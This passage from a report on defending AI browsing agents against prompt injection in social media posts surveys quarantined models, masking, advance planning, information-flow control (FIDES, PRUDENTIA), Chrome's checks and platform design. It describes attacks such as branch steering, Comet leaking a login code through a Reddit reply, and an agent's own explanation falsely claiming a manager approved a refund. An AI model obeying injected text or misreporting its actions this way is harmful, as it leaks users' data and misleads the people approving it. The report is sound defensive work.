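A false answer does the most damage when the agent uses it to choose what to act on. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks an agent to invite someone to a project called "dotfiles". Because users write the project names, the agent sees only placeholders for them. It asks whether each project is the right one and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's project gets a false yes, the agent sends the invitation from that project. On a social network, an agent with the same weakness could send a private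 message to an impostor. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

The quarantined model can also leak information it was given through its answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to analyze which agents leak data under attack. In the paper's account of the two-model design, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but the corrupted answer may depend on everything the quarantined model received, including secrets. If the retailer sends that model the customer's file along with the complaint, an injection in the post could make the label depend on something in the file. An attacker who can see how the retailer responds would then learn a little from each attempt. The retailer can avoid this by giving the model only the post and the question.

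Reports based on many posts are harder to distort, because the quarantined model reads each post separately. In a report on 1,000 posts, one false score changes the share of negative posts by 0.1 percentage points, so an attacker would need 50 posts to change it by 5 points. An attacker with 50 accounts could get the same result by posting a fake complaint from each, without any injection.

### Why summaries are the hard case

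A summary has to be free text, which can contain instructions. If the agent only needs to show the summary to its user, Willison's variables are enough, because the acting model never has to read it. Costa and colleagues describe a similar agent that has emails summarized and sends the summary to a coworker without reading it.

The summary may still be false. The quarantined model has to read many comments together to describe a discussion, so one hostile comment can affect what it writes about the others. The summary can also manipulate the person reading it. Willison describes one that persuades the user to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website. If another agent reads the summary, it may follow the injected instructions, much as Bankrbot acted on Grok's reply.

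Isolation is a problem when the agent must use the wording itself, for example to answer a customer's specific objection. For such cases, Nikolić and colleagues let an agent request free text after it has declared a task unsolvable. The user sees the agent's question, the original content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before the agent reads it. With this option, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as they had without masking.

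Approval works well for a name or an email address, which the user can compare with the original at a glance. A summary of 200 comments is harder to check, because the user might notice a command in it but would have to read the thread to notice that something was missing. Willison expects people to get tired of such requests and click "OK" as fast as possible. When a brand monitor runs overnight, no user is available to approve anything.

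It also matters what the user approves. Dongol analyzes an agent whose user approves a reply before it goes out. If the approval covers the next message regardless of its content, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data under that approval instead. Approving the exact wording prevents this, though an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something. In Nikolić and colleagues' work, users also approve exact wording, but of text that enters the agent.

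### An honest site, correct labels and no escaping scripts

Masking relies on the site's owner being honest. That is reasonable to assume for a large social network, where the attacker is probably a commenter. The assumption fails if the agent follows a link in a post to a website the attacker owns, because the attacker decides what to label there. The agent in Nikolić and colleagues' tests can click on a placeholder that is a link, so it also needs a list of sites it is allowed to visit. They note that half of internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, which makes such a list practical for everyday browsing.

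The labels also have to be correct. Labeling GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand took 15 to 30 rules per site. A platform could supply such rules, and if it does not, a language model can try to infer them. Nikolić and colleagues replaced all the text on a page with its length so that no injection could influence the labeling. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the remaining structure and a short description of the site, and compared its choices with labels made by people. The percentages are out of all the kinds of element that either the model or the people marked.

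| Website | Marked by both | Marked only by the model | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The Reddit result is excellent, but it may not carry over to other social networks. Booking.com was difficult because most of the names in its code are meaningless strings, and another platform's code may have the same problem. On GitLab, the model missed about one in ten of the kinds of element that people had marked. Each miss can be serious because a single kind may cover every comment on the site. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left the issue description unmasked in the WASP test, 6 percent of attacks succeeded. Extra masking is safer, but it can hide parts of the page that the agent needs.

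Masking is reliable only if users can't run scripts on the page, because a script could copy a stranger's text from its labeled region into a part of the page that the agent trusts. Social networks already try to remove scripts from posts.

### Planning before reading

A masked agent still looks at each page before deciding what to do next. Another way to isolate the agent is to have the model write the whole plan from the user's request before any part of the system reads the website.

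*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that control a computer through its screen, but whose planning model never sees that screen. The plan therefore has to cover whatever might appear there. Plans averaged about 40 branches, such as one for a cookie notice covering the page. While the plan runs, a quarantined model views the screen, finds buttons and reports which of the plan's conditions hold.

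According to the paper, the design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from 109 tasks and counts a task as successful if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the rate was 28 percent. Results depended mainly on the planning model, so newer models may do better.

An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the plan's routine for closing such notices led the agent to the attacker's website. Two methods of double-checking the screen did not reliably stop their attacks.

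*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing clicks with named functions, such as one that posts a comment. A named function always does the same thing, whereas the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The researchers examined 860 tasks from the WebArena benchmark and judged that a program written in advance could do all of them if each site offered a complete set of functions. On the Reddit-like forum, 106 of 129 tasks needed no language model while the program ran. The other 23 needed a quarantined model, for example to find posts that recommend a single book.

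These are judgments about what is possible, and few sites come close to offering the necessary functions. The forum's programming interface has only 16 functions and supports a third of the forum's tasks. Piet and colleagues also doubt that labeling untrusted content is practical, because so many web tasks depend on that content. Masking partly addresses this problem by letting the agent ask restricted questions about what it can't see.

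Chow and colleagues built a working version called Baya, writing the missing functions by hand for four kinds of site. Baya completed 77.8 percent of 581 tasks, compared with 55.1 percent for ordinary browser agents. On WASP, no injection diverted Baya with any of the three models tested. When a program fails, the planning model may see the error and try again, but the error message must not quote anything from the website, since a quoted post could carry an injection into the new plan.

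Baya took more than five minutes per task on average, while the browser agents took one minute. It cost $0.70 per task, much less than the masked agent. In the WASP attacks on the forum, it completed between 61 and 78 percent of the users' tasks, so it was less reliable there than its overall score suggests. Chow and colleagues' security goal does not cover false answers, so Baya would not stop the hostile complaint's text from getting the complaint marked urgent.

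Planning in advance suits a site that an agent visits often, because someone has to write the functions and update them when the site changes. Masking suits tasks where the agent needs to explore, and requires only labels. Planning in advance can't handle a request like "read the complaints and do whatever each customer asks", because the posts would supply the tasks.

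## How can an agent's powers be limited after it has read a post?

An agent that answers a customer's specific objection has to read the customer's words, so content isolation can't fully protect it. The software around the model can still limit what the agent does next. It can block actions based on what the agent has read, restrict which websites the agent may use, or enforce fixed rules about payments and recipients. Most of these limits work even if the model doesn't detect the attack, though some rely on a person to decide cases the rules don't allow.

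### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels every piece of data an agent handles and checks the labels before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by a team at Microsoft, applies this method in a system called FIDES.

Each label records the data's integrity, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and its confidentiality, which lists the people who may read it. The user's request is normally trusted, while a public post is untrusted and anyone may read it.

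When the model writes something new, the program can't tell which parts of the context influenced it. It therefore gives the result the most restrictive combination of all the labels involved. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

Here ℓ is a label, and the join, ⊔, combines two labels. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so anything derived partly from an untrusted post is untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers on both lists, so {Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ben, Carl} = {Ben}.

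Kolluri and colleagues use two policies to decide whether to allow an action. The trusted action policy requires that the agent chose the action in a trusted context (ℓ(context) = T). A developer can require the same of particular details, such as who receives a payment. The permitted flow policy lets the agent send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if every recipient may already read the data (*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)).

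Consequential actions such as deleting a project must satisfy the trusted action policy. Sending data must satisfy either that policy or the permitted flow policy. If the context is trusted, the user probably wanted the data sent, and if the flow is permitted, the recipients are allowed to see the data.

### A brand monitor tries to send an email

Suppose an analyst asks a brand-monitoring agent to compare today's posts about a client with last week's confidential report and email the result to the client's manager. One post contains an injected instruction to email the confidential report to a stranger.

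1. The context starts out trusted, because it contains only the developer's and the analyst's instructions.
2. The agent opens last week's report. The context is still trusted, but only the analyst and the manager may now read what comes out of it.
3. The agent reads the posts. Since T ⊔ U = U, the context becomes untrusted.
4. The model obeys the injected instruction and tries to email the old report to the stranger. The context is untrusted and the stranger is not a permitted reader, so both policies fail. The program blocks the email or asks the analyst.
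5. The model tries to email the comparison to the manager. The context is still untrusted, but the manager may read everything in it, so the permitted flow policy allows the email.

The program stopped the theft without recognizing the injection, but the hostile post may have distorted the comparison the manager receives. If the agent had read only public posts, the permitted flow policy would have let it email their contents to anyone, so an attacker could have used the agent to send spam.

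A developer can prevent the spam by letting the agent send email only when its context is trusted, but the agent must then keep the posts out of its context. FIDES does this by storing the posts in variables and having a quarantined model read them, as in Willison's design. The quarantined model's summary can still be false. Requiring the email's text to be trusted too would stop the agent from emailing a false summary, but it would also block every report based on public posts.

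### What the checks cost

In tests of FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. The cases they rejected across all the agents included attacks that only changed the agent's text, so the zero doesn't rule out false summaries.

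The checks also block harmless work. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent with checks did badly on Slack tasks because reading one untrusted message could block its later actions. FIDES avoided some of these blocks by keeping messages in variables. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies already allowed many actions in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Using OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks to 68 percent. Some failures were intended, such as those on banking tasks that told the agent to follow the instructions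 in a file.

Kolluri and colleagues noticed that FIDES doesn't give its model the policies, so the model may read untrusted text unnecessarily and then have its next action blocked. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, gives the model the labels and policies and requires it to explain why it needs the text before opening a variable. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

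They ran both systems on AgentDojo and counted the approvals needed in tasks that the agent completed.

| Model | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, PRUDENTIA | Tasks completed without approval, FIDES | Tasks completed without approval, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

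The paper's main result, up to 1.9 times fewer approvals, comes from o4-mini. PRUDENTIA reduced approvals more than fivefold with GPT-5, but with GPT-4o it required three times as many as FIDES. Its benefit therefore seems to depend on a model that can take the rules into account when planning. PRUDENTIA also costs more, at about 4 to 6 cents per task on GPT-4o compared with 2 to 3 cents for FIDES.

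On WASP, PRUDENTIA stopped every injection with all four models tested and needed no approvals, but WASP's tasks never depend on the post's content. If an agent had to read a complaint before deciding what to click, its context would become untrusted, and each later click or keystroke would need approval unless the user had endorsed the complaint.

Endorsing public posts is risky. If a user endorses a thread without noticing an injected instruction, the agent's actions based on that thread are no longer restricted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the reviewer always stops hostile requests, so their results don't measure this risk.

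### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. Its example is an agent that sorts problem reports on GitHub. A hostile report may persuade this agent to open a private file. The framework allows that but then marks the context as private, so the agent can't post a public comment. The agent also can't change any files, because it has read untrusted text. The secrecy rule alone would not stop an abusive comment that revealed nothing private.

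Microsoft lists several weaknesses in the framework. If a developer forgets to label a data source, the framework treats its data as trusted and public. One untrusted report makes the rest of the run untrusted, unless the developer explicitly removes the report from the context. When the framework asks the user for approval, it doesn't show all the label information behind the request.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub's tools for labeling issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This could fail for complaint triage, because if an employee copies a customer's public post into a private repository, any instruction injected in the post would be labeled trusted.

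The labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer the day's emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco has emailed to ask about them but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without approval.

### Chrome's limits on actions and websites

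Chrome limits its agent by checking each action it proposes, without tracking every piece of data. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that decides whether each action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the main model can try another plan, or return control to the user after repeated failures.

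The critic is the kind of independent check that Brave recommended, and it has the same difficulty with broad tasks. If the agent's job is to answer complaints, for example, a critic that can't see the complaint has little basis for judging a promise in the reply. An attacker might also influence the critic indirectly, because the critic reviews actions proposed by the main model, which has read the page.

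Chrome also limits which websites an agent can use, through what Google calls Agent Origin Sets. One list contains origins that the agent may read, and another contains origins where it may also click and type. To shop for a recipe, an agent might be allowed to read a cooking site and fill a cart at a grocery store. A separate check, which also sees no web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since an address can carry private data.

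According to Parker, the first version tracked only the origins where the agent could click and type. That may partly explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found the preconditions for data theft between websites in Chrome with Gemini in early 2026. They didn't attempt a complete attack on Chrome, so it is unclear whether the critic would have stopped one.

Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of the agent, called auto browse, on January 28. By August, Chrome was tagging pages that the agent visited in the background in the user's browsing history, as Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, explains. Companies could also apply their rules against data leaks to agents. In October, Google extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India, and warned that pages can contain instructions designed to manipulate agents,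 according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

These limits, like the same-origin rule that Trail of Bits proposed for agents, do little against an attack that stays on one social network. They may also miss attacks on tasks that need two sites. One of Berschadski's examples is a recruiting agent that reads public profiles and creates files in the company's applicant system. Both sites are relevant and creating files is the task, so a hostile profile could distort the file created from it without obviously triggering either check.

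Parker says Google's automated tests of Chrome prioritize attacks through social media posts and ads. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer helps.

### Separate and signed-out sessions

An agent that isn't signed in to the user's accounts can't misuse them. In the separate browser that Trail of Bits recommends, Comet would have had no open mailbox to read the login code from. A separate browser also prevents an injection from signing the user in to the attacker's account or adding illegal websites to the user's browsing history, both of which Trail of Bits achieved in its tests.

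A signed-out agent can still write a false summary. It can also leak anything in its conversation, for example by putting a detail the user mentioned into a web address. Starting a new conversation for each public thread reduces what it can leak.

Many social networks hide most posts from visitors who aren't signed in, so an agent that monitors mentions of a brand may need an account. The company can give it a separate one with no private messages, contacts or administrative rights, so that an attacker who hijacks the agent gains only that account's powers. An agent that must answer the company's messages needs more access. Trail of Bits suggests dividing such access into narrow tools, such as one for Gmail alone, but concedes that this could require dozens of tools and make the agent less flexible on unfamiliar sites.

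### ceLLMate's rules on web requests

*ceLLMate* applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to a website, because the effect of a click depends on the page. Deleting a post requires a particular kind of request, no matter how the agent reached the button.

This approach requires each website to publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The site's developers or another trusted party must write permissions for those actions. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model that sees only the task and the permissions chooses the smallest set needed. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension blocks actions outside it.

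Permissions can include conditions, such as letting an agent place an order only if the total is at most $50. A hijacked agent could still place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count orders and allow only one.

The extension blocked all 12 of the researchers' scripted GitLab attacks. It increased the time for a series of page visits from 13.9 seconds to between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds. In a separate test on shopping, travel and programming sites, three leading models chose the right permissions for at least 94 percent of tasks in each category. They were less reliable when a shopping task also required details such as a price limit, getting everything right 81 to 97 percent of the time.

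The ceLLMate extension can't stop an agent from misusing an action that its task requires. Its evaluation left out WASP's forum attacks because most of them involve harmful comments, and the user's task already requires permission to comment. This is a serious gap for social media, where an agent that is allowed to reply can insult someone or publish private data. ceLLMate does not track where the data in a request came from, so a company would have to combine it with information-flow control to catch such a leak.

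This defense also depends on websites publishing accurate sitemaps. The one for GitLab, written by hand, covers 51 functions. If a sitemap leaves out a harmful action, the defense adds no protection against that action.

### Limits a company can set itself

A company that uses an agent to sort complaints or monitor its brand can start by giving it a read-only account, without waiting for browsers or social networks to change. The restriction must be in the account's permissions, not only in the agent's prompt. A read-only agent can't reply or delete anything, but it can still leak private data if it can open outside addresses.

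The company can also use separate agents to read posts and reply to them. In the earlier furniture example, one agent reads the complaint and returns a category and a ticket number. Another looks up the order and chooses an approved reply, but never receives the post. If the first agent passes on a free-text summary instead, the injected instruction may reach the second agent. Complaints that don't fit an approved reply can go to an employee.

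An agent's spending needs a limit on each payment and a limit on the total. If the agent can refund up to $50 at a time, an attacker who posts 100 false complaints could collect $5,000. A daily limit of $200 would cap the loss at $200 a day. The payment system should enforce both limits so that the agent can't change them.

For a brand monitor, restricting who the agent can email is often the simplest protection. If the email system lets the agent write only to the client's manager, an injected instruction can't make it email the report to anyone else. The email itself can still leak data, because a link or image in it may send information to an outside server when the manager opens it. Microsoft treats such links as public channels unless the company has approved the destination. Sending reports as plain text removes the images, but a manager who clicks a hostile link could still be at risk.

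These measures interfere little with routine work, but they are less suitable for a personal assistant whose user wants to write to new people and buy from new shops every week.

### What human approval stops

Human approval works best when the action is rare, easy to understand and clearly unrelated to the task, like the Reddit reply in the Comet attack. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause the agent before it makes a purchase or sends a message. Chrome uses a fixed list to identify sensitive sites, but some of the other checks depend on models that can miss cases.

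Asking the user for approval too often weakens this protection. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people get used to security prompts and approve them without thinking. Microsoft says that approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance". Neither source measured how often people approve a browsing agent's hostile requests, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

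The number of approval requests can become unmanageable. On WASP, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of between 1 and 3.7 approvals per case to comment or upvote, depending on the model and site. At three approvals per complaint, a company with 1,000 complaints a day would have 3,000 requests to answer, which would take more than four hours at five seconds each.

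Even a careful reviewer will make mistakes. If a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of stopping each hostile request, independently of the others, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten gets through.

A person may also approve a hostile request because it looks reasonable. In PRUDENTIA, fixed rules decide when the program must ask for approval, so an attacker can't stop it from asking. But Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to influence what the person sees, and they leave the design of the request to future work. If the agent explains its own action, the explanation comes from a model that has read the hostile post, and it may falsely say, for example, that a manager has already agreed to a refund.

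An accurate approval request can mislead too. "Refund $40 for a broken table" may describe what the agent will do, but the reviewer can't tell whether the customer bought a table. The request should include the order record, the exact amount and recipient, and the source of the claim, all taken directly from the company's systems. Showing the reviewer everything the agent has read is less useful. Trail of Bits expects people to accept long previews without reading them, which it calls "security theater", though it thinks previews can help with short texts.

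For some payments, Chrome asks the user to complete the last step instead of approving a description of it. The user sees the shop's own page, with the total and delivery address. An attacker who controls only a review normally can't change that page. Completing the step takes longer than clicking "OK", so this approach suits occasional purchases better than answering a queue of complaints.

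## How does a platform's design change the exposure?

Chrome can limit what an agent does after it reads a comment, but the social network controls who can post the comment, how long it stays up and whether the agent can reply. Most of the network's posting controls exist to stop spam, which depends on volume. An injected instruction can work with one comment from one account, as it did against the Comet browser, so strict spam controls may do little to protect agents.

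### The cost of an account

Moltbook promotes a model of one agent per person, but Zenity Labs found it easy to create more accounts. Zenity used these accounts to publish posts and upvote them. One of its posts received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's own accounts.

Making accounts more expensive mainly hurts attackers who need many of them. In the earlier example of a report on 1,000 posts, the attacker needed 50 hostile posts. If each came from a new account and an identity check added $2 per account, that attack would cost $100 more. An attack like the one on Comet would cost only $2 more because it needs one account.

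Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost. That number could reflect good detection, accounts that are easy to create, or both, and it doesn't show how many bots remain. According to Social Media Today, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit may ask an account to confirm there is a person behind it if something suggests otherwise, "including automation (hi, web agents)". An attacker who types a comment by hand would pass this check, while the victim's browsing agent may be more likely to trigger it.

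### Text that people don't see

About 87 percent of the injected instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were invisible to a person looking at the page. About half were in HTTP headers, which commenters can't set. But social networks have their own ways to hide text, including spoiler tags, collapsed replies and image descriptions written for blind users.

Link previews bring in text from other websites. When someone posts a link, the network usually copies the linked page's title and description and shows them under the post. Khodayari and colleagues found 221 injected instructions in page metadata, many of them in the fields that supply these previews. They warn that such text can spread to other services that copy it, but they did not test whether any of it reached an agent through a social network.

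Readers can't report text they haven't seen, so hidden instructions may stay up longer. A platform could withhold spoilers and collapsed replies from an agent until the agent opens them. It should keep giving the agent image descriptions, because blind people may use browsing agents too, but it could mark them as written by users. The mark helps only if it reaches the agent. Models followed injections more often when they received pages as plain text, which drops such information.

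### Ranking and time in view

Some posts stayed on Moltbook's "Hot" list for more than 17 days, so an agent that fetched the list every half hour would have read each one at least 816 times. Zenity notes that Moltbook's public code refers to a ranking formula like Reddit's, which should lower a post's rank as it ages, but the live site didn't behave that way. A working formula would gradually push a popular injected post out of view, even if nobody recognized it as an attack.

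Ranking has less effect on what an agent reads when it searches for posts or opens a particular thread. A brand-monitoring agent, for example, may collect every mention of its client, including posts with no votes, so an attacker can reach it without a popular post.

### Posting limits and duplicate checks

A posting limit for each account does little to restrict an attacker who can easily create more accounts. Under Moltbook's limit of 48 posts a day, an attacker with 20 accounts could publish 960.

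Duplicate checks could work well against crude attacks, because most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were near-copies of one another. A platform can also detect the same text across hundreds of threads, while an agent may see it only once. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid automated accounts from publishing "duplicative or substantially similar posts" on one account or across several.

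### Speed of removal

If agents read a thread at a steady rate, the number exposed is that rate multiplied by the time the hostile comment stays up. At 20 agents an hour, a comment that moderators remove after six hours reaches 120 agents, and one they remove after half an hour reaches 10. Reddit's count of removed accounts can't be used in this calculation because it doesn't show how long their posts were visible.

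When a platform removes a post, copies remain on other companies' computers. X requires developers, in its developer guidelines, to delete their copies within 24 hours of its removing a post. This should keep a brand-monitoring agent from reading the hostile post again the following week. However, if the agent has already written the injected instruction into its notes, deleting the post may not remove the instruction.

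### Posting back and spreading

The attacker could collect the login code because Comet was able to reply on Reddit. X began restricting automated replies on February 23, 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a program using X's API can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. OpenTweet (2026), which sells posting software, says the restriction applies to self-serve customers and was still in force in late August. X also requires written approval for any AI reply bot and allows only one automated reply per interaction.

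These rules make it harder for a hijacked bot to post under strangers' messages. They are less effective against leaks, because the person who mentions the bot may be the attacker, as in the Grok case. They also apply to the API, while a browsing agent can reply through the website. X bans "scripting the X website" and threatens permanent suspension, but it has to detect the agent first, and the suspended account may belong to the victim.

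An injected instruction may also tell agents to repost it. If *n* agents read each copy and a share *p* of them repost it, each copy produces *np* new copies on average. With 50 readers and 1 percent reposting, *np* is 0.5, and the chain ends after an average of two copies, including the original. With 200 readers at the same repost rate, *np* is 2, so each round has twice as many copies as the last until the attack runs out of new readers or the platform intervenes. A platform can lower *n* through ranking and removal even if it can't change *p*.

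Other Moltbook accounts published variations of Zenity's posts. Zenity didn't measure what share of readers did so, and people may have directed some of those accounts, so *np* for Moltbook is unknown.

### Reddit, X and Moltbook compared

In this table, "observed" marks something researchers tested or saw, "stated" marks a published rule or a company's claim, and "reasoned" marks an inference.

| Design choice | Reddit | X | Moltbook |
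|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | Suspicious accounts may have to confirm a person is behind them (stated) | No multiple automated accounts for the same purpose (stated) | Extra accounts were easy to create (observed) |
| Text people may not see | Comet read a comment behind a spoiler tag (observed) | Image descriptions and link previews could carry instructions (reasoned) | Agents use an API, so they may not know what people see (reasoned) |
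| Time in view | Older posts lose rank (reasoned) | A search can find unpopular posts (reasoned) | Minutes on the new list, over 17 days on the Hot list (observed) |
| Limits and duplicates | Automated accounts must avoid spam (stated) | No near-identical automated posts (stated) | One post per half hour after the first day; suspensions for duplicates (observed) |
| Removal | About 100,000 bot accounts a day (stated) | Developers must delete copies within 24 hours (stated) | Some posts stayed up for weeks (observed) |
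| Posting back | Comet replied to the attacker (observed) | Most API replies need a mention or quote first (stated) | Agents can post, comment and vote (observed) |

The table doesn't show whether Reddit or X is safer, because most of its entries for X are rules, and a rule doesn't show how often the company enforces it. ChatGPT Atlas leaked data at nearly the same rate on the imitation Reddit and X pages that Wang and colleagues built, but tests on imitation pages can't measure moderation on the real sites.

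### Labels that platforms could supply

A platform's operator knows which words on a page came from users. It could give agents each post as a record with separate fields for the author, the time, the text and the type of content, such as a comment, profile or image description. The program around the model could mark the text as untrusted before the model reads it. An agent monitoring a brand could also count authors instead of posts, so one person posting 50 times wouldn't be counted as 50 angry customers.

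The platform has to fill in these fields itself, because a commenter can type "official staff message" into a comment. The software also has to keep the fields attached to the text. X already tells developers not to remove timestamps or metadata when they display posts. Applying the same rule to text that developers give to a model would extend this protection to agents.

Bankrbot's mistake with Grok showed that knowing a post's author isn't always enough. X requires automated accounts that use its API to carry an "Automated" label. If a payment bot can read the label, it can refuse orders from any account that has it.

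For agents that use the website, the platform could put trust labels in the page's code to mark which parts strangers can write. The agent's software would then mask or restrict those parts. Nikolić and colleagues compare this to Content Security Policy, in which a website lists the scripts a browser may run and the browser enforces the list.

The initial work seems small, since Nikolić and colleagues labeled each site by hand with 15 to 30 rules. They note that OpenAI already asks website owners to add descriptive tags so that ChatGPT Atlas can use their pages more reliably, and they suggest adding trust labels the same way. A platform would have to update the labels whenever it redesigned its pages.

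### What the platforms' rules cover

X has a rule on prompt injection, but it may not protect other companies' agents. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the terms that took effect on January 15, 2026, forbid "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". A post that attacks Grok would probably break this rule, but one aimed at a visitor's copy of Comet might not, because Comet isn't one of X's services.

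X's automation rules don't cover injected instructions or hidden text. The closest provision is a recommendation that reply bots filter their responses based on sensitive language in names and posts.

Some of X's privacy rules may be more useful. X tells companies to request private details by direct message instead of in public posts, and generally requires them to get a person's consent before linking that person's X account to customer records. If the furniture retailer followed these rules, its complaint agent would often have no customer file open when it read a hostile post. X's *Developer Policy* also requires services that post on a user's behalf to show the user exactly what will be published. A similar step on Reddit would have shown Comet's user the login code before it became public.

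The same policy may make injected posts harder to study. Developers need X's written permission to publish research that uses its API to identify rule-breaking content. If X's terms ban injected instructions, a researcher who used the API to count them would probably need that permission to publish the results. X has separate provisions for some research under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Reddit's 2026 measures mainly target bots that post. According to PPC Land (2026), CEO Steve Huffman announced on March 25 that Reddit would label permitted automated accounts, keep removing spam and bots, check that suspicious accounts are run by humans, and improve its tools for reporting bots. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) says the "[App]" labels were due to appear on profiles from March 31. Postpone, which sells scheduling software, describes a separate Reddit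 policy that requires automated accounts to register and label themselves. None of these measures targets a person who writes instructions for someone else's agent.

In late 2025, Reddit used its Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of the site, to ban a community devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT. Reddit might be able to apply the same rule to injected comments, but the ban doesn't show that it does so.

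Meta's October 2026 dispute with businesses was over its own access to their websites. In *Meta to Literally Every Business User*, McKay (2026) reported that new terms would let Meta scrape the website of any business that used its services commercially, and suggested that Meta wanted a stronger legal basis for web-browsing agents such as Muse. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* that Meta then revised the terms. A company that runs social networks may therefore also send agents to read websites whose owners object.

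### Who should bear the cost?

Social networks can fairly object that they didn't invite many of these agents. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause in which X forbids access except through its published interfaces. An agent's developer can also limit the harm from injected comments on every website at once, while a platform can act only on its own site.

This objection is weaker when a platform encourages automation. *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X launched an API that lets brands build automated response agents. X can hardly call those agents uninvited. Even when agents are uninvited, the platform can label users' text more accurately and with less effort than dozens of agent makers who each have to guess.

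X assigns much of the responsibility to the account holder. *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) says that from October 9 users are responsible for their use of X, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". This is reasonable when someone tells an agent to send spam, but much harder to justify when the user asked for a summary and could not see the instruction the agent followed.

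Some people plant instructions to keep bots away. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,141 injections meant to protect personal information, spread across 1,501 hosts, and 151 directed at social media bots. A website owner can also use robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid, although AI agents don't always obey it. Social network users can't edit the network's robots.txt, so an instruction in their profile may be one of the few ways they can object to bots.

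But protective instructions can also harm innocent people, such as a blind user whose agent returns nonsense instead of a summary. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that neither side is "uniquely justified or at fault". They note that 53 percent of the injections tried to corrupt the agent's output instead of stating a clear access rule. They call for machine-readable access rules that sites can enforce, and question whether robots.txt is enough. On a social network, such rules could include a setting for each account or post that tells agents not to read it.

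Agent makers should bear most of the burden, because they decide what their products can do after reading a stranger's post. Platforms should provide labels and access settings, which only they can build into their sites, and should take full responsibility for agents they run themselves. An agent can respect a protective instruction without obeying it as a command, for example by telling its user that the author doesn't want AI tools to summarize the post.
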